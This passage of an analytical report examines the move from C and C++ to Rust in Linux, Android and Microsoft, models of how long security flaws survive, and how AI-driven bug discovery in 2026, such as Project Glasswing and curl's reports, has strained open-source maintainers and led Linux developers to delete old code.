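| 6.18 | 19,041,645 | 36,077 | 0.19% |
| 6.19 | 19,222,910 | 89,286 | 0.46% |

Most of the jump in 6.19 came from syn, an existing library that the developers copied into the kernel, so the change from 6.17 to 6.18 is more informative. Between those two versions, Rust made up about an eighth of the kernel's net growth, although it was less than a five-hundredth of its total code. ojeda (2026), the head of the Rust for Linux project, calculated in *Lines by C vs Rust* that Rust code in the kernel had more than quadrupled in a year, excluding imported libraries.

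Extrapolating from these numbers can easily produce absurd forecasts. In *Lines by C vs Rust*, LWN reader tux3 (2026) jokingly extended the trend until the kernel was 113% Rust. If Rust kept quadrupling every year and C stopped growing, Rust would catch up in about four years. But Phoronix described an addition of just over 40,000 lines in Linux 7.2 as big. If there were five or six releases a year and each added that much, Rust would take almost 90 years to catch up.

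The Rust code is mostly in drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate particular devices. LPC's *Rust for Linux* (2025) lists seven uses in the official kernel, including two graphics drivers and Binder, which Android apps use to communicate. Code that every Linux machine needs is harder to move to Rust, because some older kinds of processor have no suitable Rust compiler. In the discussion of tux3's count, ojeda hoped a second compiler would be ready for at least one major kind of processor in 2026 or 2027.

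The kernel's maintainers decide which changes to accept, so they could speed up the move away from C. In December 2025 LWN reported that the graphics subsystem was "about a year away" from refusing new drivers written in C. patrick_g (2025) found this surprising in *No resistance to change?*. Such a rule would affect every company that makes graphics chips for Linux, whatever its programmers thought of Rust, but it would leave existing C drivers in place.

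### Windows, Git and the exceptions

Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) lists Windows, Android and the version-control program Git alongside Linux as large projects that keep their C and add Rust around it. In September 2026 Microsoft made Rust a "Tier One" language for its own developers, the same status as C++, C# and TypeScript, according to Slashdot's *Rust is Now a 'Tier One' Language at Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft's programmers can now choose Rust as a standard option, but they don't have to stop using C++.

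Developers do sometimes replace working C code. In version 26.10 of Ubuntu, a widely used Linux system, the basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files are Rust programs. Chromium's developers have replaced several parsers. These programs and parts of programs are small and have well-defined jobs, so they are much easier to rewrite than an operating system.

### Why Android's developers leave old code alone

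Android's developers write new features in Rust, Java or Kotlin, and mostly leave the existing C and C++ alone except to fix bugs. They also put a lot of work into interoperability, which lets code in one language call code in another. Without it, a programmer adding a feature in Rust might first have to rewrite everything the feature depends on.

This seems too timid to do much good, since most of the dangerous code stays. Google's argument for it is that flaws are concentrated in new code. Suppose that people find and fix flaws at a steady rate, so that each flaw has the same chance of discovery every year. If the average flaw lasts *L* years, the fraction of an original batch that remains after *t* years is

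*e*^(−*t*/*L*)

and half of the batch is gone after about 0.69 × *L* years. Google's simulation used an average life of 2.5 years, which gives a half-life of about 1.7 years. It also assumed that the codebase doubles in size every six years and that developers take ten years to switch new code to safe languages, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

A simpler version, in which the unsafe share of new code falls by ten percentage points a year, is easy to work out by hand. Each new line of C or C++ brings the same number of flaws, and each new line of safe code brings none. The table starts every quantity at 100. It also shows what happens if the average flaw lasts 4.1 years, a longer estimate from independent research:

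| Year | C and C++ code | Latent flaws (average life 2.5 years) | Latent flaws (average life 4.1 years) | Latent flaws without the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 122 | 113 | 116 | 126 |
| 4 | 143 | 116 | 123 | 159 |
| 6 | 162 | 108 | 121 | 200 |
| 8 | 175 | 87 | 105 | 252 |
| 10 | 178 | 47 | 72 | 317 |

After ten years the codebase has 78% more C and C++ than at the start but, assuming Google's figure for the average life of a flaw, fewer than half as many latent flaws. The number of flaws rises for the first four years because the codebase grows faster than developers change their habits. A manager who judged the policy after three years would see more flaws than at the start and might well cancel it.

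In the same model, rewriting old code is a poor use of programmers' time. At the start, 56% of the code is more than five years old, but it holds only 8% of the latent flaws, or 17% with the longer average life. A team that rewrote all of that older code would therefore replace more than half of the codebase but remove less than a fifth of the flaws.

### How long do flaws last?

All of this holds only if the model's assumption about how flaws die off is correct. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) provides the best independent test. The researchers studied 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL, and estimated how long each of more than 5,000 flaws had existed before developers fixed it. They did this by finding out when the lines changed by each fix had been written. The estimates are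 unreliable for any single flaw but work well for averages.

The flaws lasted an average of 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, with a half-life of 1,041 days. The exponential curve fitted the data very well for flaws up to about 11 years old. Averages for individual projects ranged from about two years for Chromium to more than eight for the network tool Tcpdump, so Google's 2.5 years may not apply to another company's code.

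However, Alexopoulos and colleagues saw no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer flaws. The average age of fixed flaws had been rising by about 43 days a year, as it would if developers were introducing fewer new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones. But in that case the distribution of ages should also have changed shape, and it stayed exponential.

Shi, Zou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, which examined 263 flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, but recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. This supports Google's strategy, because changing the language of new code would matter less if experience and better tools had already made new C++ much safer.

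Very old flaws are more common than the simple curve predicts, at least among bugs in general. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 Linux kernel bugs, including many with no effect on security. They lasted 2.1 years on average. If their lifetimes followed an exponential curve with that average, fewer than 1% would have lasted ten years or more, but 4.2% did. One buffer overflow lasted 20.7 years. A mixture of easy and hard bugs would produce this pattern, because people find the easy ones quickly and mostly hard ones remain in old code.

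Any study of this kind can measure the life of a flaw only after someone has found it. Old code may contain flaws that existing methods would practically never find, and the averages leave these out. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe how fuzzing of Linux's USB code turned up one batch of flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, when a researcher resumed the work. Academics then found more in code that others had already fuzzed extensively. The half-life therefore depends on how people search, and a new method can turn up flaws in code that seemed to have matured.

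Fixing a flaw in the latest code does not immediately protect people who run an older version. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6,464 Linux CVEs across six long-term versions of the kernel. Developers fixed the newer versions sooner, while the older ones still had unresolved flaws. A flaw's severity made almost no difference to how quickly it was fixed. A company that ships devices with an old kernel benefits less from the aging of code than Google's calculation suggests.

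### Android improved faster than the model

The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell by more than three quarters between 2019 and 2024, according to figures in The Hacker News (2025). The simple simulation can't explain this decline, because in it developers would still be finding slightly more flaws after five years than at the start.

Android's developers were already writing a lot of Java, so their transition may have been further along in 2019 than the model assumes. But even if they had stopped writing C and C++ completely that year, 14% of the flaws would have remained after five years, assuming flaws last 2.5 years on average. That is not far below the real figure. In fact, they were still adding more C++ than they deleted in 2025.

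So something else must have helped. Google suggests that its work to make the old code safer may have contributed. Researchers may also have spent less time looking for memory errors, or Android's flaws may have been easier to find than average. The new-code strategy probably accounts for a large share of the improvement, but a company that copied it without Google's fuzzing and hardening would probably progress more slowly.

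### Fewer revisions and fewer rollbacks

In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's own programmers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android for the first time, according to Vander Stoep. The figures are lines added minus lines deleted, and they exclude code from chip makers and other outside companies. In 2022, Android's programmers added very little Rust.

Google was writing similar amounts of new code in Rust and C++, so it could compare the two. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes and, for changes of similar size, needed about 20% fewer revisions. The largest difference was in rollbacks, with medium and large Rust changes withdrawn about a quarter as often as C++ ones. A year earlier, Google had reported that Rust changes were rolled back less than half as often.

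Changes matched by size can still differ in difficulty. Programmers tend to choose Rust for new components with clear boundaries, while a C++ change often alters old code that many other parts of the system rely on. Changing such code is more likely to break something in any language. Many of the developers wrote both languages, but this only partly rules out that Rust attracts better programmers, since it doesn't tell us who wrote which changes. A fourfold difference is large enough that some of it is probably due to the language, but we can't tell how much because Google did not assign tasks to languages at random.

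Safer code can also make other protections unnecessary. Chromium normally runs risky code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage from an attack but slows the program down. Developers could remove the sandbox from Chromium's QR code generator when they wrote it in Rust, and Google reports that the generator became 20 times faster.

### Security came first at Google, productivity later

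The order of events at Google suggests that security, rather than productivity, prompted its move away from C++. The Android team began moving new work to safe languages around 2019 because memory-safety flaws were becoming more costly and complicated to manage. Vander Stoep's data on reviews and rollbacks, which might suggest that programmers leave C++ for productivity, came years later.

eWeek's editors had hoped that a security reputation would lead customers to put pressure on suppliers, but few people who buy a phone know which languages its makers used. The beliefs that mattered here were those of engineers who dealt with the flaws themselves, and their employer bore the cost. Security also seems to have been the main reason at Microsoft. *Microsoft élève Rust au rang de langage de premier plan* describes the Tier One decision as part of the company's effort to reduce memory errors.

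For individual programmers, the two motives are hard to separate. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, went from skeptic to strong supporter of Rust. According to *Rust contribuera au succès de Linux et rendra la programmation plus ludique*, he argues that Rust removes common kinds of flaw, makes code easier to maintain and makes programming more fun. A maintainer who reviews other people's patches benefits from all three.

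Productivity could matter more for the companies that switch next. In Meyerovich and Rabkin's survey, programmers ranked speed of development above safety as a reason for choosing a language. Evidence that Rust saves time removes a common objection from managers who knew C++ was risky and accepted the risk.

Google is an unusual company, though. It controls most of Android's code, has enough Rust experts to review the work, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 to improve interoperability with C++. That work continues, according to the Rust Foundation's *Rust/C++ Interop Initiative* (2026). Review times for Rust at Google fell markedly between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects that the team had become better at the language. A company with two programmers who are new to Rust would start with slower reviews.

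Android is also growing quickly, so its developers can change the mix of languages in its code just by writing new features in a different one. A manufacturer that makes small corrections to a 20-year-old industrial controller mostly edits existing C files and writes few new components, so it may never find a natural point to switch.

Companies other than Google and Microsoft also show signs of interest. The chip maker AMD advertised for a programmer in 2026 and called Rust a "core technical direction" for its graphics software (*AMD создаёт команду для внедрения Rust в GPU-стек*, 2026). But AMD was then setting up a small team, roughly the stage Android had reached several years earlier. All of these companies are large suppliers of low-level software with thousands of engineers, so their experience is a good guide to what the rest of the industry could do, but not to how soon it will.

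### The case for staying with C++

Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, objects to critics who treat C and C++ as one language. Modern C++ has containers that track their own size and pointers that free memory automatically, and a programmer who uses them consistently avoids many errors common in C. Stroustrup proposes enforcing such use through profiles, which are sets of safety rules that a programmer can switch on for a program. The compiler then rejects code that breaks the rules, or adds checks that run with the program. If profiles worked well, companies could make billions of lines of existing code safer without retraining anyone.

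The main difficulty is ruling out use-after-free bugs, because the compiler must determine how long each piece of memory will remain valid. Rust's compiler gets this information from strict rules about which part of a program owns the memory, and from the programmer where the rules are not enough. Old C++ code doesn't contain this information. Critics of profiles argue that a compiler would either miss many errors or reject much correct code, which programmers would then have to change by hand. The C++ standards committee left profiles out of C++26, the 2026 version of the language, so companies cannot adopt them yet.

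Herb Sutter, who chaired that committee for many years, accepts in a 2024 essay, *C++ safety, in context*, that C++ has too many memory errors, but argues instead that it doesn't need to eliminate them all. Sutter thinks people would no longer be having this discussion if C++ had 90% to 98% fewer, because programs in safe languages have security flaws too.

A reduction in Sutter's range, 90% to 98%, would leave C++ with 10 to 50 times fewer flaws. Suppose, pessimistically, that the 4% of Android's Rust in unsafe blocks has memory-safety flaws as often as C and C++ do, and that the rest has none. Rust would then have 25 times fewer flaws than C and C++, which is within the same range. If C++ could reach the upper end of that range, there would be little security reason to leave it.

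The disagreement is over whether C++ can achieve a 90% reduction in memory errors. The best evidence for Sutter's view that it can is the bounds checking in the hardened standard library, which Google has switched on across much of its C++ code with an average slowdown of only about 0.3%. C++26 includes a version of it. But bounds checking does almost nothing about use-after-free bugs, which were half of Chrome's serious memory errors, so even perfect bounds checking would have left Chrome with at least half of those errors, far short of a 90% reduction.

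C++'s defenders have a stronger argument when they warn against rewriting tested code. Old programs contain years of fixes for problems that nobody wrote down, and a rewrite can bring those problems back. Botmonster Tech reports that the Rust versions of Ubuntu's commands drew 44 security advisories. None were for memory bugs, as Rust's supporters had promised, but users still received new flaws in tools that had worked for decades. Attackers can exploit other kinds of errors too, including those in programs that delete files.

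Google agrees with much of this. Its engineers do not recommend throwing away old code, and rewriting it looks wasteful under the same mathematics that favors safe languages for new code. Google disagrees with Sutter and Stroustrup mainly about what programmers should use for the next component. On that point the evidence favors Rust, which developers can already use and which Google has tested on millions of lines of code, while the most ambitious improvements to C++ are still proposals. The hardened library is the better first step for a team that must keep extending a large C++ program and has no practical way to add Rust.

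### A deadline without a penalty

Government agencies have added pressure to move. The US National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022. In October 2024, CISA and the FBI went further in a list of bad security practices for suppliers of software to critical infrastructure. They called it dangerous to start new products in C or C++ where a memory-safe language was readily available. For existing products, they asked suppliers to publish a roadmap by January 1, 2026 for removing memory-safety flaws from their most important code, such as code that faces the network or handles encryption. Products due to lose support before 2030 didn't need a roadmap.

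The request was voluntary, with no penalty for missing the deadline. CISA and the FBI did not create a public list of roadmaps, so it is hard to count how many suppliers complied. Google described its strategy publicly before the deadline, but it had begun following that strategy five years before CISA and the FBI made the request. Microsoft made its Tier One decision eight months after the deadline. Neither company's timing suggests that the deadline caused much migration. The deadline may have had more effect on companies that sell to the government and had no plan, but they would have had little reason to say so publicly.

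In June 2025 the NSA and CISA published joint advice closer to Android's method. They recommended memory-safe languages for new code and for the riskiest existing components, and acknowledged that rewriting everything was often impractical.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, has more force. It covers most hardware and software products with a digital connection sold in the EU. It requires suppliers to ship products without known exploitable flaws and to provide security updates, usually for at least five years. From September 11, 2026, suppliers must report a flaw that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

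The Act shifts the cost of flaws to suppliers, who must investigate, report and fix each one for years. This gives them a financial reason to ship fewer flaws, even if their customers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. The Act does not require any particular language, but it strengthens the case for using Rust or another safe language in new products. For an old product, the cheapest way to comply may be to keep the C++ code, test it harder and release patches faster.

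## How fast does AI find flaws, and how fast are they fixed or exploited?

A company that keeps its old C++ code and relies on patching has to fix flaws at least as fast as other people find them. AI made that much harder in 2026 because it sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them.

### 93,450 CVEs by early November

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expected about 66,000 CVEs for the whole year in its midyear update, when the count was running more than 46% above its original forecast. By November 9 the count had already reached 93,450, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The US National Vulnerability Database had recorded 45,207 by July 27, or about 217 a day, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software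 flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). VulnCheck's total implies about 460 a day after that.

Large suppliers found many of these flaws in their own products. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year earlier. Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622, and the company credited AI for the surge. In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws it had found while testing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Two versions earlier, it had found less than a tenth as many with an older Claude model.

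Besides AI, FIRST's forecasters cited three causes: organizations clearing backlogs of unnumbered flaws, more security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the growing amount of software.

Linux's CVE count is especially easy to misread because it measures repairs. It can rise because developers are fixing more old bugs, even if the kernel is getting safer. The count has gone from about 500 per release to nearly 2,000. Since February 2024, the kernel's developers have assigned their own CVE numbers, normally only after a fix is in a stable version. They give one to almost any bug fix that might affect security, because nearly any bug in the core of an operating system could help an attacker somewhere.

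### curl's 34 reports

In open-source projects, the person who checks whether a reported flaw is real is often an unpaid maintainer. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and said that some now got hundreds at once. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick needed 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report, so 200 reports would take 100 to 200 hours.

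The maintainers of curl, a widely used C program for transferring data, have seen AI reports go from mostly worthless to often useful. In early 2026 they received so many bad reports that they stopped paying for them and left HackerOne, the service they had used to receive them. They returned a month later because the alternatives worked less well, but did not resume payments, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Reports then arrived at twice the 2025 rate, and about 15% or 16% described real vulnerabilities, a higher share than before AI tools became common, according to clawdbytes's (2026) summary of an account by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. At 45 minutes per report, the maintainers still spend about five hours reading for each real vulnerability.

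Even the strongest models found few serious flaws in curl. Mythos Preview scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). One was real, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends maintainers findings no person has reviewed, and the first reports arrived on November 5, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. VulnCheck examined 34 of the reports. Curl's developers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were, all of low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine.

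Six out of 25 is far below the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic lists as valid across all projects. The rates differ partly because different people checked the findings. Security firms hired by Anthropic produced the 94.2% figure, and they counted real bugs that a maintainer would not fix because, for example, no attacker could normally reach the code. curl is also among the most heavily tested C programs in the world, so it has fewer easy flaws left. Its results are therefore a poor guide to what AI would find in a neglected project.

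In a pilot, GitHub and its owner Microsoft did more of the checking before they contacted maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects. A Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the process. A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix. They spent about two days on each project. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release.

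The kernel's maintainers have tried to reduce the work with stricter rules. According to the blog post *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, they now want AI-found bugs reported openly to the relevant maintainer, with a tested way of triggering the bug. They want the reports to be open because several people with similar tools are likely to find the same bug, so it is hardly a secret.

### What became of 37,966 findings

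The most detailed public record of AI-found flaws comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began with about 50 partners in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers could find them with similar models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws. Most of these must be in the partners' own software, because Anthropic's figures for open-source projects are much smaller.

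Critics and supporters quote very different numbers for the open-source work, partly because they are counting different things. In July, the usual ones were 23,019 findings, 1,611 entries in Anthropic's public ledger and 126 CVEs. By early November all three had grown:

| What was counted | First figure | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates: every crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it | 23,019 (May) | 37,966 |
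| Entries in the public ledger | 1,611 (May) | 7,349 |
| CVEs that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic | 126 (July) | 442 |

A ledger entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding's details. It lets Anthropic prove later what it knew on a given date without revealing the flaw now. CVEs are a narrower measure because maintainers often fix bugs without requesting a CVE number.

Maintainers had fixed at most about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 of the 37,966 findings by November 2. Its main dashboard listed 629 as fixed, but the ledger listed only 217. The two have disagreed for months. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard in September. The ledger hides most details until a finding's disclosure deadline has passed, which might explain some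 of the gap. VulnCheck compared the ledger's 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and called the result a "staggering failure", which is unfair to maintainers because they hadn't been told about most of the findings.

The May figures, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied to a security mailing list, make it possible to work out how quickly findings moved through each stage:

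| | May 22 | November 2 | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

The bottleneck for open-source software is repair, including the time maintainers spend deciding what needs it. As Anthropic says, human triage, the checking of findings before it reports them, limits its rate of disclosure. But even at that rate, maintainers were getting more than six reports for every patch. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). At 23 patches a week, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

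That estimate is probably too gloomy. Some maintainers fix bugs without telling anyone, so Anthropic may be missing patches. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings without an outside check, often at the maintainers' request, and some of those will turn out to need no fix. And severity matters more than the total. Of the findings Garrity could compare, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high, so much of the backlog can safely wait.

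Companies fix their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, its customers used a Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, about 700 a week. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to the businesses controlling the code they were repairing, though the flaws may also have been easier to fix. A volunteer who maintains an old library in the evenings lacks the staff and budget to patch that quickly, and large companies depend on such libraries too.

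The published CVEs are also some new evidence on whether AI finds mostly memory errors. On November 2 Anthropic listed 95 of them with a type, and about two thirds of those were reads or writes outside the intended memory, or use-after-free bugs. Most were in C and C++ programs such as FreeRDP, LibreOffice and Wireshark, so the high share of memory errors may again reflect which code was examined. But one of the out-of-bounds writes was in Firecracker, a Rust program for running virtual machines.

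### Patches that look right

If AI could write the fixes, maintainers might catch up. Some human researchers already send fixes with their reports. The security company Trail of Bits had submitted 64 sets of proposed changes to open-source projects by June, when it published *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). But maintainers must be able to trust a patch, and AI-written patches often contain errors that are hard to spot.

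1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, on six serious flaws in programs including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The researchers chose recent flaws so that the models would not have seen the real fixes in training. In Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Hoodlet, one of the researchers, explains that earlier studies often used flaws six to 18 months old, which can make models look better than they are. Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw. The researchers threw out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch, which left 6,080:

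| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the failed patches left at least one way to exploit the original flaw. New flaws were much less common, appearing in about 4.5% of patches, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. Better instructions helped, but even with carefully checked information about the flaw and how to fix it, only 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the information was wrong.

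More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were still fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a Java toolkit, both models often tried to neutralize dangerous characters in the input, but the proper repair was to replace the component that ran the input as code. PHP's developers made much the same mistake with magic quotes.

An attempt at a patch cost $2.11 with one model and $2.81 with the other, so at the average success rate a clean patch costs roughly $8 to $11. Recognizing a clean patch is harder, because a reviewer has to reject about three bad patches for every good one, and many of the bad ones pass the obvious test of blocking the known attack.

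These failure rates should not be applied to flaws in general, because all six flaws needed changes in several places, which makes them harder to fix than a missing length check. 1Password also acknowledges that its settings, which imitated those of an ordinary developer with limited time and money, may have held the models back. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Anthropic responded to the study by saying that models had become better at writing patches than at verifying them, and that the remedy was to run the patched program against real attacks instead of only reading the code. That should catch many patches that leave a flaw open, but it will be less effective at catching unwanted changes in behavior unless the project already has good tests for how the program should behave.

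### Thirty days to fix a serious flaw

Anthropic will soon give maintainers less time to fix flaws before publishing them. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws reported on January 1, 2027. Flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure, can get more time. Anthropic argues that other models will increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping them private for three months no longer protects anyone.

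Anthropic says it is seeing more of this rediscovery but does not publish a rate. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Duplicates in the ledger jumped from two to 1,670 between September and November. *About this dashboard* (2026), published by Anthropic, defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump is evidence of poor record-keeping and of maintainers receiving some bugs twice. VulnCheck later cited it as proof that other people were finding the same flaws, but duplicates by this definition don't measure rediscovery.

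According to Anthropic's May figures, the high and critical flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, counting only those already fixed. Thirty days should be enough for a maintainer who gets one such report, but it is not enough for one who gets 20. The shorter deadline will therefore help users whose maintainers can meet it and expose the rest.

### From a finished patch to an installed one

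A finished patch still has to reach users. Linux developers must first backport the fix, which means copying it into the older versions that many devices run. Przymus and colleagues found that they don't always do so. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, then releases its kernel updates every two weeks, so an ordinary fix waits about a week for the next release, or longer if it misses the cutoff for testing.

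The owner then has to install the fix, which took organizations in Verizon's study a median of 43 days for known exploited flaws. Together with Canonical's week, that gives attackers about seven weeks to study the public fix and use the flaw against unpatched servers.

Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean more updates to install, though. FIRST's forecasters found that suppliers were putting more fixes into each release, not releasing more often. An administrator who installs Microsoft's monthly update has about the same amount of work whether it contains 100 fixes or 622. Installation therefore remains the slowest stage for products from large suppliers, which have the staff to write patches quickly. Faster discovery does make skipping an update more dangerous, because more known flaws stay open.

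### Fourteen of 1,061

By July 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, according to Garrity. That is about the same as the rate for all CVEs. VulnCheck's November count for Anthropic's finds alone was lower still, at two out of 442. Exploitation in general has also grown much more slowly than discovery. In the first half of 2026, the number of CVEs was 45% higher than in the previous six months, but the number of flaws newly known to be exploited was only 10% higher. (That number includes 28 flaws in AI products, which are a separate problem from flaws that AI finds.)

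All of these counts will grow, because attackers often start using a flaw long after it becomes public. VulnCheck's report gives the age of each of the 495 flaws that it added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in those six months:

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
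| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

Only 39% of the flaws had been exploited within a month of publication, and 70% within a year. If flaws found by AI follow the same pattern and had been public for between a month and a year by July, the 14 known cases would eventually grow to between 20 and 36, or 2% to 3% of the total. This rough estimate suggests that the share would still be small after allowing for the delay.

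Attackers seem to be getting faster, but the evidence is mixed. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within a month was about 200, almost the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. A large increase in published flaws can also lower the median without any attacker speeding up, because a larger share of the flaws available to attackers are then new.

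Some security companies report a negative time to exploit, while VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days, because they measure it differently. The companies with negative figures usually count from the day a patch came out and include zero-days, which attackers used before that day. Zero-days can make the average negative even when the median is positive. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, another five days after and a third 20 days after, the median is five days but the average is about minus 12. VulnCheck's list also includes many flaws that attackers first used years after publication. A company that looks only at recent flaws, or at break-ins by skilled attackers, leaves most of those out and gets a much lower number.

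The negative figures show administrators that patching quickly cannot stop every attack. VulnCheck's figures are better evidence that quick patching still stops most attacks, since more than three quarters of the exploited flaws had no known attacks until at least a day after publication.

The low exploitation rate for AI-found flaws is good news, but it mainly covers flaws that defenders found, so it is little guide to what attackers do with AI. Each of the 1,061 flaws was counted because somebody publicly credited an AI tool with finding it, usually after reporting it so that the supplier could fix it. A criminal who finds a flaw with the same tool has no reason to say so, and when the attack is discovered, the flaw will be recorded as an ordinary zero-day.

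## Are AI-found flaws and AI translation leading projects to delete or rewrite unsafe code?

When maintainers get more reports of AI-found flaws than they can check, they can delete the code or rewrite it in a safer language instead of continuing to fix it. In 2026, Linux developers deleted some of their oldest code. The same year, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a browser, used AI to translate more than half a million lines of code into Rust in 11 days.

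### 138,161 lines out of Linux

In April 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, accepted a change that removed 138,161 lines from the kernel, according to Slashdot. The deleted code supported ISDN (an early digital telephone service), amateur radio networks, an old telecommunications technology called ATM, and network cards mostly from the 1990s. It made up only about 0.35% of the kernel's roughly 40 million lines (TechSpot's count), but was about one and a half times as many lines as all the Rust in Linux 6.19.

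Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer who prepared the change, wrote that to survive the "LLM-pocalypse" the code had to "find a dedicated owner or get deleted", as quoted by Mountaineer, a forum user. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Privacy Guides' *Linux Removes Support for Legacy AppleTalk Protocol in Response to AI Patches* (2026) reports that, in the same message, Kicinski said a colleague's estimate that the networking maintainers spent about 40% of their time checking LLM output "sounds about right". The figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but even half of it would be one full day of a five-day week.

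Other developers gave the same reason. According to the patch for the amateur radio code, quoted in *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports*, nobody had stepped up to help with the AI-generated reports, so the code had to go "to protect our sanity". Andrew Lunn had proposed deleting 27,646 lines of drivers for old Ethernet cards. In Tom's Hardware's *Linux may be ending support for older network drivers*, Lunn says these drivers caused little trouble until newcomers began examining them with AI and fuzzers, and that fixing them "makes little sense if it is not clear they have users".

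Maintainers had tried to delete this code before, but each time someone had wanted to keep it. Since the number of users is unlikely to have changed much, the extra work is probably why they succeeded this time. Besides AI, Kicinski blamed that work on syzbot, an automated fuzzer that had long been finding bugs in old kernel code, and on the beginners who tried to fix those bugs.

Even false reports could have this effect, because a maintainer must read a report to find out that it is false. Leemhuis, a kernel developer who discussed the removals online, was not sure whether the outstanding reports described real flaws or only possible ones that nobody had bothered to check. TechSpot reports that the deleted code had contained dozens of CVEs, so some of the danger was real. Unused code can be a risk because many Linux systems load a network protocol automatically when a program requests it,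 which sometimes lets an attacker reach code the computer's owner has never heard of.

AppleTalk, a network protocol that Apple introduced in 1985 and dropped in 2009, was next. It had just received a burst of AI-generated fixes, which Kicinski said "nobody is reviewing". Including patches with the bug reports didn't save the code, because someone still had to check them. In November, Greg Kroah-Hartman deleted 8,931 lines of support for VME, a system for connecting circuit boards. *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel* (Rudra, 2026) reports that he said nobody used the driver and LLMs kept trying to find security bugs in it. He had deleted an old driver for Moxa hardware in August for similar reasons.

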